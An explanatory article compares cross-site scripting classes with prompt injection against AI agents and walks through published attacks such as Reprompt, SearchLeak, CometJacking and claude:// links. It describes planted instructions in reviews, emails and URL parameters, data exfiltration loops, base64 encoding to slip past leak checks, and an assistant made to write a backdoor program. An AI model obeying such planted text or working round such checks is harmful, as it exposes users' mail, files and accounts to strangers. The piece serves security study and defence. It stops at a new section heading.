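# Stored, reflected and DOM-based attacks on AI agents: does the web security split apply?

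## What do stored, reflected and DOM-based mean in web security?

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack on a website's visitors. An attacker gets code into a page of a site that the visitor trusts, and the visitor's browser runs the code as if it came from the site. Security engineers commonly classify these attacks as reflected, stored or DOM-based, according to the route the code takes into the page. The same classes might apply to AI agents, which are language models that browse, read mail and act on a user's behalf, because text planted by a stranger can similarly direct what they do. How useful the classes could be for agents depends on how useful they are on the web, where their meaning has changed more than once.

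A web page reaches the browser as a single text in HTML, the markup language of the web. This text contains the words to display, the instructions for displaying them, and sometimes scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. The browser tells these apart by punctuation, mostly angle brackets. Most sites build their pages on request and insert text that other people supplied, such as a user name or a comment. If a site inserts that text unchanged, and it contains a script with the right brackets around it, the browser cannot distinguish it from the site's own scripts. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for cross-site scripting (XSS) in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes all the variants to the same fault, a failure to neutralise outside input before it goes into a page.

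The script does harm because it gains the site's authority. Under the same-origin policy, browsers let a script access the pages and data of the site it came from, but not those of other sites. A script on a gossip blog cannot read the bank statement open in the next tab. But the browser treats a script inserted into the bank's own page as the bank's. That script can read what the page shows, send it elsewhere and make requests as the customer. It can often copy the cookies that the site uses to recognise a logged-in customer. CERT (2000), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in the first advisory on the subject that encryption does not help, because the connection between the customer and the real site is genuine.

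XSS is still a current problem. It ranked first for the second year running in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports more than 970 cases that the company handled in its own services between January 2024 and mid-2025.

### One script, three routes

Suppose an online shop sells kitchen goods, and a tester has a harmless script that only opens a small box containing the word "hello". Testers like such scripts because the box proves that the browser ran the code. A real attacker would use a harmful script but deliver it the same way.

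In reflected XSS, the server copies a script from a request into the page it sends back. Suppose a customer types "kettle" into the shop's search box and gets a page headed "Results for kettle". The page's address also contains the word, after a question mark, and the server copies it into the heading without checking it. The attacker writes an address with the script as the search query and emails the link to a customer. When the customer clicks it, the browser sends the script to the server as part of the address, the server returns a results page with the script in its heading, and the "hello" box appears. The attack affects only people who follow the attacker's link. The server receives the full script every time, so its logs may well hold a copy, but the shop has saved nothing that it will serve to other customers.

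In this route, the malicious code comes from a link that someone other than the user wrote. Site owners were slow to take this seriously because, as CERT explained, they saw no reason why a user would enter malicious code that only that user would see.

Stored XSS needs no such link. The shop lets customers review its products, and the attacker posts a review of a kettle with the script in the text. The server saves the review in its database and includes it in the kettle's page from then on. Anyone who opens that page becomes a victim, and the attacker need not know who they are. The server receives the script once, with the review. Later visitors send ordinary requests, and the script appears only in the server's responses.

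The shop's staff read reviews too, and a script running in an administrator's browser has the administrator's powers. *Don't Trust The Locals* (Steffens, Rossow and colleagues, 2019) recalls the 2013 break-in at the Ubuntu forums, where attackers used a stored flaw in the forum software to take over an administrator's account and then compromised the whole database. Investigators could recover the payload, the text that carried the attackers' code, because it was still in that database.

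The DOM-based class takes more explaining. A web address can end in a "#" followed by text called the fragment, which can, for example, make the browser jump to a particular place on the page. The browser does not send the fragment to the server. The standard for web addresses, in a passage that appears in a mailing-list message from Reschke (2010), requires the browser to split it off before fetching anything. Code already in the page can still read it. Suppose the shop has a gift page, a fixed file that is the same for everybody and contains a small program written by the shop. The program reads a name from after the "#" and writes "A present for Ana" across the top.

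The attacker sends out a link to the gift page with a script where the name should be. When a customer clicks it, the browser requests the page and the server returns the file unaltered. The shop's own code in the page then takes the script from the address and writes it into the page, and the browser runs it. As with the search box, the attack hits only people who follow the link. But this time the server receives a request that looks like any other and sends out a clean page. This class of attack is named after the Document Object Model, or DOM, the browser's working model of an open page. Page code can read and change the DOM, which includes the page's address.

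An attack can be DOM-based without using a "#". OWASP's *DOM Based XSS*, a reference article from a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, gives the example of a language menu whose default setting comes after a question mark in the URL. The payload therefore reaches the server, which ignores it, and the page's own code then writes it into the menu. Moving the payload behind a "#" produces the same attack, except that the server never receives the payload. Both versions are DOM-based because code running in the browser takes the payload from data in the browser and inserts it into the page.

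### Klein's third kind

The term "cross-site scripting" is older than the division into stored, reflected and DOM-based attacks. Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009) dates it to January 2000, when a small group of the company's security engineers circulated suggestions including "Fraudulent Scripting" and "URL Parameter Script Insertion", and settled on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day. They meant roughly what engineers now call the reflected form. CERT's advisory, published on 2 February, already described both code that one user plants on a message board for another, which discussion sites had long guarded against, and malicious links, which many sites had overlooked.

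By 2005 the division into reflected and stored was standard, but Klein (2005), in *DOM based Cross Site Scripting, or XSS of the Third Kind*, argued that it rested on a mistaken assumption that the payload always travels from a browser to the server and back, either to the same browser at once or to any browser later. Klein's counterexample was a page much like the shop's gift page, where the server never embeds the payload. In the summary that SecuriTeam sent to its mailing list as *DOM Based Cross Site Scripting* (2005), he described his contribution as noticing that existing attacks belonged to a different kind and that the difference had practical consequences.

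Most of the paper, which also circulates online under the heading *Evading standard detection and prevention technologies*, covers those consequences. Cleaning input on the server does little when the problem doesn't start in the server's output. The automated scanners of the time sent a test string to a site and looked for it in the reply, so a site with only DOM-based flaws would pass. A payload placed after a "#" in the URL never reaches the server, so it doesn't appear in the server's logs and a filter in front of the server can't catch it. Klein recommended checking the data in the page code itself or moving the logic back to the server. He noted that attackers can read checks in the page code, since every visitor receives them.

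Klein acknowledged limits to this claim. In two of the earlier attacks he drew on, the payload was in the user-name part of the address, which browsers send to the server in encoded form. Some DOM-based attacks therefore leave a trace on the server. He also conceded that there were few examples in the wild.

In December 2006 Stefano Di Paola and Giorgio Fedon showed that Adobe's PDF plug-in could run part of a URL's fragment as a script. According to OWASP, an attacker needed only a link to a PDF on the target site, even if the site's own pages had no flaws, and visitors stayed exposed until they updated their reader. By 2012 IBM was reporting client-side JavaScript flaws in 40% of a sample made up of the Fortune 500 and 178 other leading sites. IBM sold the scanner that produced this figure, and the scanner also counted flaws other than XSS, so the figure is a rough sign of growth at best.

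### Two questions in three classes

Klein's DOM-based class can overlap with the other two. "Reflected" and "stored" describe whether the payload came with the request or was saved earlier, while "DOM-based" describes whose code put the payload into the page and where that code found it. Every attack can be classified in both ways. For example, an attack is both stored and DOM-based if a script sits in the browser's own storage for a month before page code inserts it.

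OWASP's *Types of XSS* acknowledges the overlap and sets out the repair that a group of researchers began using around the middle of 2012. They introduced two new terms. In server XSS, the server includes untrusted data in the page it generates. In client XSS, code in the browser adds untrusted data to the page through an unsafe JavaScript call. Either can be stored or reflected, which gives a table of two columns and two rows. With the kitchen shop filled in, it looks like this:

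| | Server: the server's code inserts the payload | Client: code in the browser inserts the payload |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflected:** the payload comes with the request | The results page repeats the query in its heading | The gift page writes out the text after the "#" (DOM-based); or page code sends a query to the server and inserts the reply |
| **Stored:** something saved the payload earlier | The product page includes the saved review | Page code reads back a name saved in the browser (DOM-based); or page code fetches saved reviews from the server and inserts them |

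DOM-based XSS is therefore part of the client column. It covers cases where the data comes from the browser itself, such as the page's address, but not cases where page code mishandles data the server has just sent. If the server writes the kettle review into the product page, the attack is stored server XSS. If the shop rebuilds its site so that page code fetches the reviews after the page loads, the same attack becomes stored client XSS, but it is still not DOM-based because the review comes from the server.

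The columns show where the payload is inserted, which can differ from where it is kept beforehand. In 2000, CERT described how a script that runs once in a victim's browser can rewrite a cookie. If the site's server builds its pages from that cookie, the script will reappear on every later visit. The payload is then kept in the browser, although the flaw is on the server.

Dave Wichers, then a member of OWASP's board, set out the table in a 2012 talk. In *Unraveling some of the Mysteries around DOM-based XSS*, he argued for classifying by the "sink", the point at which untrusted data becomes live code, because that is where a developer has to make the repair. On the server, the usual repair is encoding, in which the server replaces an angle bracket with a code that the browser displays as a bracket but does not treat as markup. In the browser, the usual repair is to use a JavaScript call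 that can only insert plain text. A developer who knows the column therefore knows which repair to make. The table was challenged in 2025, but it separates two questions that the three older names combine. The numbers sometimes used in place of those names are more likely to cause confusion, because MITRE lists reflected XSS as Type 1 and stored as Type 2, while OWASP's *Types of Cross-Site Scripting*, an archived page, has them the other way round.

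The distinction between the stored and reflected rows is more contentious. Wichers held that it changes only how likely an attack is to succeed, not the nature of the flaw or the defence. MITRE likewise treats the consequences as the same in both cases. That is right for a single victim, since the "hello" script can do the same things whether it came from a link or a review. But it leaves out the number of victims, because one malicious review can reach every customer who looks at the kettle until somebody deletes the review.

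The number of people a stored attack reaches also depends on where the payload is kept. A payload stored on the server can reach every visitor, but Steffens and colleagues studied a form of the attack in the bottom right cell of the table, where the payload sits in the browser's own storage. They argued that researchers should recognise at least four classes. Because no central database holds a copy, the attacker has to plant the payload separately in each victim's browser, for instance by running the café wifi that the victim uses or by luring the victim to a page that exploits another flaw. The payload then runs on every visit to an affected page, without any suspicious link. Using a browser adapted to trace untrusted data through page code, the researchers found an unfiltered path from storage to live code on more than 8% of the 5,000 leading domains, and on 21% of those that used stored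 data at all. They judged at least 70% of the vulnerable sites open to these two kinds of attacker.

Microsoft grades the severity of an XSS vulnerability by how sensitive the exposed data is and how much the victim has to do, not by whether it is stored, reflected or DOM-based. An attack that steals login tokens without a click counts as critical, and one that needs the victim to act ranks lower. Of 265 XSS cases between July 2024 and July 2025, the company rated 263 important and two critical. Stored attacks tend to need fewer clicks, so the class gives engineers a first guess at how much the victim has to do, which they then have to check.

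### Agents, context and prompt injection

An agent is a language model connected to tools, accounts or a browser, which acts for a user over several steps. Leaving images aside, the model itself only takes in text and produces text. Its context is all the text it reads before producing its next output, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far in the task. Tools are functions that the surrounding software provides, such as fetching a web page, searching a mailbox or placing an order. When the model's output calls a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. If a user asks an agent to find a good kettle, a shop's reviews are likely to become part of the context.

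For an AI agent, a session is a single conversation or task, and the software discards its working context when the session ends. On the web, a session is instead the period when a site treats a visitor as logged in. Persistent state is anything that outlives an agent's session and can be read in later ones, such as saved memories, files, document indexes and databases. For example, an agent uses persistent state when it notes that its user prefers steel kettles and reads that note a month later.

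In a prompt injection attack, text from an attacker enters the model's context and the model follows it as an instruction. The payload can be ordinary sentences rather than a script. In direct prompt injection, the payload arrives in the user's own input, usually because the user is the attacker and wants to bypass the developer's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, it arrives in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the user is usually the victim. For example, a kettle review that tells shopping assistants to recommend the most expensive model is an attempt at indirect injection. Both terms describe how the payload enters the context, but neither specifies whether any of it remains after the session ends.

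## What corresponds to a script, a page and a server when the target is an agent?

Published work on AI and cross-site scripting covers two attacks. In one, a language model writes a real script and a browser runs it. In the other, the model reads an attacker's text and acts on it, with no script involved. The two are easy to confuse because both involve prompt injection and can steal data, but only the second needs new counterparts to the script, the page and the server.

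### Script that a model writes

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an attack through the chatbot DeepSeek. The attacker's prompt contained a script, disguised by encoding it as a jumble of letters, and asked the model to decode it and reply with only the result. The chat page inserted the reply without making it safe to display, so the browser ran the script, which could read the user's login token and cookies.

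Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify this as reflected XSS because the script came straight back in the reply. They say it would be stored XSS if the application saved the reply in a support ticket and showed it to someone else. They also describe a DOM-based variant, in which page code inserts the reply with an unsafe call. OWASP defines DOM-based XSS more narrowly and would class this variant only as client XSS, because the reply comes directly from the server.

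The stored, reflected and DOM-based classes apply here because this is ordinary XSS with an extra step, in which the model passes the payload along. The flaw is in the page that displays the reply, and encoding the model's output fixes it.

The same researchers also built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket site with an assistant that can fetch web addresses. In one attack, they planted a review falsely announcing that the assistant could now fetch a certain internal address. When another user asks about the concert, the assistant reads the review along with the other event data and may then request that address, which outsiders cannot reach directly. The model takes the place of the browser's script engine here, so the review needs no script and encoding its angle brackets would achieve nothing.

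### Matching the parts

Wang, Chen and colleagues write in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) that planted text can act as a "script" for an agent that browses the web. If that text is the script and the model is the engine that runs it, the context corresponds to the page. Software assembles both the page and the context on request, mixing the owner's material with text from other people.

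Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, express the assembly of a context as a formula. Leaving out the subscripts for session and step, it is:

C = A(I, H, p, q)

C is the context and A is the code that assembles it. I stands for the developer's instructions, H for what has happened so far in the session, q for the current input, and p for whatever the code has read from persistent state. In the kitchen shop, A corresponds to the server's page-building code, I to the page template, q to a customer's search for "kettle", and p to a saved review.

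H has no close equivalent in the shop. A page starts afresh each time it loads, but an agent's context accumulates, so an instruction the agent read on one site can still be in its context three sites later.

Xie and colleagues distinguish p from the whole persistent state, which they write as P. A payload in P has no effect on the model until the assembling code selects it, just as a malicious review has no effect until somebody opens the kettle page. The code may load some saved material in every session, such as a file of the user's preferences, and other material only when a search or tool call retrieves it.

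Persistent state therefore corresponds to the shop's database, except that the shop saves a review as the customer wrote it, while an agent may save a summary in its own words. Paraphrasing would stop a script from running but may not make an instruction any less effective. For this reason, Xie and colleagues count an attack as stored if its influence survives, even if none of its wording does.

Much of the code that assembles the context usually runs on the assistant operator's servers, like the shop code that builds a results page. But some may run on the user's device, for example in a browser extension or side panel that collects text from the open page and adds it to the context. This part corresponds to page code.

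The session cookie corresponds to the agent's connected accounts. A script in the shop's page can use the customer's login at that shop, while an agent may have access to a mailbox, a calendar and several shops at once. The attacker does not need to steal these logins, because the agent already uses them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority.

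| On the web | For an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Payload, an instruction in ordinary language | No special punctuation marks it off from other text |
| Browser's script engine | Model | The model follows a payload only some of the time |
| Page | Context | Earlier text can stay in the context for the rest of the session |
| Site's database | Persistent state | The agent may reword what it saves |
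| Server code that builds the page | Assistant code on the operator's servers that assembles the context | Little, apart from what it assembles |
| Page code | Assistant code on the user's device that adds to the context | Page code belongs to one site, while a side panel may read many |
| Session cookie | Connected accounts | One agent may hold logins for many services |
| Origin | None inside the model | Software around the model can supply part of it |

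### The missing origin

An origin is the scheme, host name and port number in a web address, which together identify a site in practice. The same-origin policy compares a script's origin with that of the data it requests, so an XSS attacker has to get a script into the bank's own page.

An attacker who targets an agent can skip that step. Agents take in a page as a screenshot or as plain text, and Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that an advertisement and the site's own checkout button look alike to the model in that form. As a result, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues, the payload can stay on the attacker's own page, and an agent that has already read the user's bank details in the same session can carry them there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in or added agents and concluded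 that in several, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Engineers have begun to rebuild something like an origin in the software around the model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design for Chrome. For each task, a component that sees no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent gets read-only access to some of them and can read, click and type on the others. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act.

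Iqbal's system, INTACT, works inside a single page. It records which party created or changed each element and shows the model one element at a time, so that the text of an advertisement cannot influence the decision about the checkout button. It also asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. Iqbal tested it on 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks. Only 12.8% of the attacks got past the planning stage, compared with 73.1% with a conventional planner, and none of those that got past INTACT's planner got further than a request for the user's consent. INTACT has to keep its own records because the browser's are too coarse. Of the elements that INTACT traced to third parties, the browser had attributed 58.7% to the site itself.

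These labels would not separate the shop's text from its customers' text. Iqbal assumes the site is honest and trusts whatever the site's server delivers, which would include the kettle reviews. Web origins have the same gap, and stored XSS depends on it. Even an exact equivalent of web origins would therefore leave agents open to instructions in reviews, comments and other user-written text on a trusted site.

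### Two tests for any attack

For agents, it is simpler to ask separately the two questions that the web's three names combine:

1. Does the attack's influence on the agent survive the session?
2. Does code on the user's device insert the untrusted text into the context, and if so, from what source?

An attack is stored if its influence survives and acts in a later session, and session-bound if its influence ends with the session. A reflected attack is a session-bound attack whose payload arrived in the request that triggered it. Xie and colleagues point out that direct and indirect prompt injection can each be session-bound or stored.

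The second test identifies client-side attacks, in which the assistant's code on the user's device puts the untrusted text into the context. A client-side attack is also DOM-based if that code took the text from the browser's own data, such as the end of a web address, rather than from something the website's server sent.

Suppose a company offers a mail assistant that reads a customer's inbox, sends messages and keeps notes on the customer's preferences. The assistant runs on the company's servers, and a side panel in the customer's browser can add the open page to the assistant's context. An attacker who wants copies of the customer's invoices could try to get them in three ways.

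**A link to the assistant.** The attacker sends the customer a link to the assistant's website, with an instruction after the question mark in the address. When the customer clicks it, the company's server copies the instruction into the assistant's context as if the customer had typed it, and the assistant forwards the invoices. The attack is reflected, not client-side, because the server inserted the instruction and none of it remains after the session. The first test concerns only influence on the agent, so the attacker keeping the invoices doesn't affect the result. If the company saved a transcript of the session and the assistant consulted it a week later, the same link could produce a stored attack.

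The attacker sends the customer an email claiming that an outside address checks all invoices. When the customer asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the email and saves the claim as a note. The next week, the customer asks the assistant to deal with an invoice. The company's server loads the note into the context, and the assistant sends a copy of the invoice to the attacker. The attack is stored because the claim lasted beyond the first session, and it is not client-side because the server inserted the text both times.

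The attacker sends the customer a link to a genuine page on a supplier's website, with an instruction after the "#". The customer opens the page and asks the assistant in the side panel to draft a message about it. The panel's code copies the page's full address into the context, including the instruction, which the supplier's server never received. The attack is client-side, and it is DOM-based because the instruction came from the address. If the panel had instead copied an instruction from a comment that the server sent with the page, the attack would be client-side but not DOM-based. Either attack is session-bound unless the assistant also saves a note.

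The email attack is harder to classify if the assistant forwards the invoices at once and saves no note. The email is still in the inbox, where a later session may find it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls this retrieval-dependent persistence: the payload stays in documents, emails or calendar invitations until a search retrieves it. The paper treats this as weaker than a saved memory that enters the context every time. Under the first test, the attack counts as stored if a later session retrieves the email and the assistant follows it again. If the customer deletes the email after one reading, the attack is session-bound but not reflected, because the customer's request carried no payload. The tests still describe this case, although none of the three web names fits it.

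### A boundary that models lack

Encoding, the usual fix for XSS, is a single rule that works whatever a review contains. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field, has a similar fix. The developer sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, and the database never treats the text as a command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection has no such fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C on the centre's blog, argues that a model does not distinguish data from instructions. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give less weight to text marked as data, but this adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies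 and recommends limiting what a deceived model can do. For example, the post favours reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. This would provide some of the protection that origins provide on the web and that agents lack.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls prompt injection "the XSS of the AI era" because both attacks exploit confusion between data and code. David C accepts that the two look alike at first, but thinks the resemblance leads web engineers to expect that prompt injection can be fixed.

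The evidence supports David C's view of the boundary. Developers already tag each part of the context by source, such as the user or a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these tags as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that a rule against following instructions in tagged data typically cannot be provably enforced.

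Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Since the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave the model a conversation in which every passage carried the user's tag, including some that the model had earlier produced as its own reasoning. The classifier rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be the model's reasoning and only 2% likely to be the user's words, which shows that the style of the text had more influence than the tag.

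This also affected what the models did. When the researchers added forged reasoning to harmful requests, 61% of the attacks succeeded. When they reworded the forgeries to remove the typical style but kept the argument, the rate fell to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak secrets, the success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the text and 70% where it measured the most.

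A browser runs a correctly placed script every time, but a model follows a payload only some of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which about 3% of 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in a more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate in the browser could still be around 2%.

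The page where text is planted also makes a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested one agentic browser, BrowserOS, with the same model throughout. Text planted on a mock Reddit page extracted staff records from an HR page in 3% of runs, while text planted on a mock Google Forms page extracted most other kinds of data in every run. An engineer can only estimate how often a model will resist planted text, whereas they can verify that a web page encodes its output.

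David C's contrast overstates the web's security by describing SQL injection as rare on websites now. Iqbal notes that it joined XSS at the top of MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses in 2025. Fixed rules work only where developers apply them. Still, a shop that encodes every review correctly has closed that route of attack, whereas a company that takes every known precaution with its mail assistant has only made a successful attack less likely.

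The web's classes still apply to agents, because they describe the route a payload takes. Klein could have distinguished his third kind of XSS even if nobody had invented encoding. Both tests for the mail assistant can likewise be answered without knowing how a model distinguishes data from instructions. However, a web developer can also use Wichers's server and client columns to choose a repair, and the analogy loses this use for agents. The second test shows which code let the text in, but the developer has no equivalent of encoding to apply there.

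Partial obedience also makes the first test matter in a way it does not on the web. A reflected payload may get a single attempt, while a saved note gets another each time the assistant loads it, without the attacker sending anything more. If the assistant followed the note 2% of the time and each reading were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 readings would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The real chance could be much lower, because readings are not independent and a model that ignores a note once is likely to ignore it again in similar circumstances. But circumstances vary between sessions, so a note that failed once may still succeed later.

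## How does a reflected attack on an agent work?

The malicious link to the mail assistant has real counterparts. Several widely used assistants accept a prompt in a web address, usually after "?q=", so that a bookmark or a button on another site can open the assistant with a question already entered. An attacker can write such a link too. Varonis, which sells data-security products, calls this parameter-to-prompt injection in *Reprompt* (2026). A parameter is a named value in a web address. Most of the published cases also come from firms that sell defences.

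The attacker writes a link that starts with the assistant's genuine domain and ends with an instruction, then sends it to the victim by email or chat. When the victim clicks it, the browser opens the assistant, where the victim is usually signed in. The assistant's code copies the instruction from the link into the place meant for the user's own request. If the assistant runs it, the model can use anything the victim has given it access to, such as a mailbox or past conversations. The attacker needs no fake website, and a filter that judges links by their domain is unlikely to block this one.

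### Links that fill the box and links that run

Some assistants only put the text in the input box, and the user still has to press Enter. Others submit it as soon as the page loads, so the user has no chance to read the attacker's text first.

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes links containing a prompt in the ?q= parameter, which ChatGPT ran without confirmation. Other parameters in the link let the attacker choose the model and turn on web search. The prompt could look harmless, such as a request to summarise a web page where the attacker had put the real instruction.

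According to Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, a link to the claude.ai website put a prompt in Claude's message box without sending it, but a link starting with "claude://" opened the desktop application and ran the prompt at once. The user might have noticed the prompt in the conversation, but the application collapsed long messages, so an attacker could start with a few innocent lines and hide the rest behind a "show more" button. Anthropic has since made the application wait for the user to send the prompt.

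That step protects users only if the box shows them everything they are sending. In *Claudy Day*, an earlier report from Oasis, Luz (2026) found that some HTML tags in a claude.ai link were invisible in the box, but the model still processed them. Even a user who read the prompt carefully before pressing Enter would have sent instructions they could not see. Anthropic fixed this flaw as well. The wait for Enter can sometimes be bypassed too. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a second, undocumented parameter that made Copilot run a prompt it would otherwise only have filled in.

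### Reprompt

Reprompt worked against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The researchers at Varonis wanted a link that would make Copilot send a user's data to a server they controlled. If an assistant can fetch web pages, an attacker can have it put the data into the address of a page on their own server and then fetch that page. The data appears in the server's log, even if no such page exists.

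Microsoft had anticipated this, and the researchers' first attempt failed. Copilot would usually fetch an address only if it had a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers gave it a reason by making the fetch part of a puzzle about a picture. They also found that the check for sensitive data covered only the first request. When they told Copilot to perform each action twice, it removed a secret test phrase from the first address but left it in the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

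A link with a fixed instruction can collect only what the attacker thought of in advance, and anyone who inspects the link can see what that was. The researchers therefore added an instruction to continue with whatever the server sent back. From then on, the data flowed in a loop:

1. Copilot fetched an address that contained a piece of the user's data.
2. The attacker's server recorded the data and replied with a new instruction, which named the next piece of data and the next address.
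3. Copilot followed the new instruction, and the loop began again.

The demonstration extracted the username first, then the user's local time, location, whatever Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. An attacker could choose each question based on the previous answers. For instance, if an early reply revealed the victim's profession, the attacker could next ask about clients. The link contained none of these later questions, so nobody could tell from the link alone what the attacker had taken.

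The victim only had to click once, and closing the Copilot tab did not stop the exchange. Varonis says there was no limit to the amount or type of data an attacker could take. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers obtained data including the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

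### SearchLeak and CometJacking

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's emails, meetings and files. The search page took its query from the web address, and Copilot followed instructions in the query instead of only searching for the words. The researchers combined a link containing such instructions with two ordinary web bugs to get the results out.

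The first bug was in how the page displayed Copilot's reply. The attacker's prompt told Copilot to find an email and write HTML that would load an image from an address containing the email's title. Microsoft's code made such HTML harmless, but only once the reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

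The page also had a list of domains from which it could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's search engine Bing was. Bing's image search accepts a picture's address and uses Bing's own servers to fetch the picture. The researchers pointed the image at Bing and included in the request an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen title. The browser contacted Bing, as the list allowed, and Bing's servers then requested that address, which sent the title to the attacker. Getting someone else's server to make such a request is called server-side request forgery.

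SearchLeak also needed a single click, although the victim could briefly see Copilot working and might notice an odd reply. The worked example extracts the subject line of one email, which can be enough to do damage because some services put a login code there. Varonis argues that an attacker could have reached anything the victim could open in the organisation's mail, calendar and shared files. This is a reasonable inference from Copilot's permissions, but the example does not test each kind of data. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, though it scored only 6.5 on the industry's standard ten-point severity scale, partly because the victim had to click. Microsoft had no evidence of malicious use.

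CometJacking, an earlier case, targeted Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in agent that users can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar. In 2025, LayerX, a browser security firm, found that Comet would take instructions from a link. A second parameter in the link normally set which collection of material the agent used. If the attacker gave it a value that Comet did not recognise, the agent read from its memory of the user instead of searching the web.

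Perplexity had safeguards against sending out sensitive data, but they missed encoded data. LayerX had the assistant convert the data to base64, a standard encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, and send the result to an outside server. In one demonstration, a link made the assistant copy the messages in a connected email account, and in another it copied calendar invitations. The victim had to open the link or be redirected to it by another page, and the attack could reach only what was in the assistant's memory or what the assistant had permission to read.

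LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity in August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". LayerX went public anyway, and The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) covered the attack that October. If the demonstrations worked as LayerX describes, Perplexity's answer is hard to defend, since one link could let a stranger steal a user's emails.

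Neither Varonis nor LayerX gives a success rate for these attacks. Models follow a payload only some of the time, so the demonstrations show that each attack was possible but not how often it would have worked on real users.

### How well the web's reflected class fits

All three attacks closely resemble the malicious search link in the kitchen shop. The victim clicks a link to a genuine site, and the attacker's text is then carried out with the victim's authority. Only people who open the link are affected. To repeat the attack, the attacker has to send a new link or get the victim to click the old one again.

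The resemblance to reflected XSS is weaker at the reflection step. In reflected XSS, the server has to send the script back in a page because the script runs in the browser. An instruction for an agent takes effect once it reaches the agent's context, and the reply need not contain any of it. In Reprompt, the visible answer could have been a remark about a picture of a bird. SearchLeak did need the browser to display something the attacker had designed, but only to get the data out after the instruction had taken effect.

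The code that puts the text into the context also varies. In the earlier mail assistant example, the company's server added the text. In the "claude://" attack, an application on the user's device took the prompt from the link and submitted it, which makes that attack client-side as well as reflected.

Reprompt also differs from a reflected script in how long it can run. A script in the shop's results page normally stops when the customer closes the page, but Copilot's exchange with the attacker's server could continue after the user closed the tab. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* therefore describes "persistent session exfiltration", which could suggest a stored attack.

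An attack can run for a long time without being stored. The word "session" adds to the confusion, because Varonis uses it in the web's sense, for the time the victim is logged in to Copilot, which can last through many conversations. Reprompt's exchange was a single task from the first fetch to the last, even though the victim was no longer watching. If the attacker's server had failed halfway through, Copilot would have had no next instruction to follow, and a new conversation the next morning would have started without the attacker's influence.

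An instruction can also take effect later in a session. Oasis showed this with Claude Desktop, using an extension that gave the model access to the user's files. The prompt in the link asked for a harmless drawing and added a standing instruction about any program the model might write later. When the user asked for a program in the same conversation, the model included code that would connect the user's computer to the attacker's. The instruction was still session-bound because it lasted only as long as the conversation, but the program stayed on the computer and could do harm whenever somebody ran it, with or without an agent.

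A reflected attack that reads saved data is still reflected. Reprompt drew on past conversations and CometJacking on the assistant's memory, but in both cases the attacker was taking information out. It would become a stored attack if the attacker put something in. Tenable gives an example of a ChatGPT link that would ask the assistant to save an instruction in its memory.

### Are these forged requests instead?

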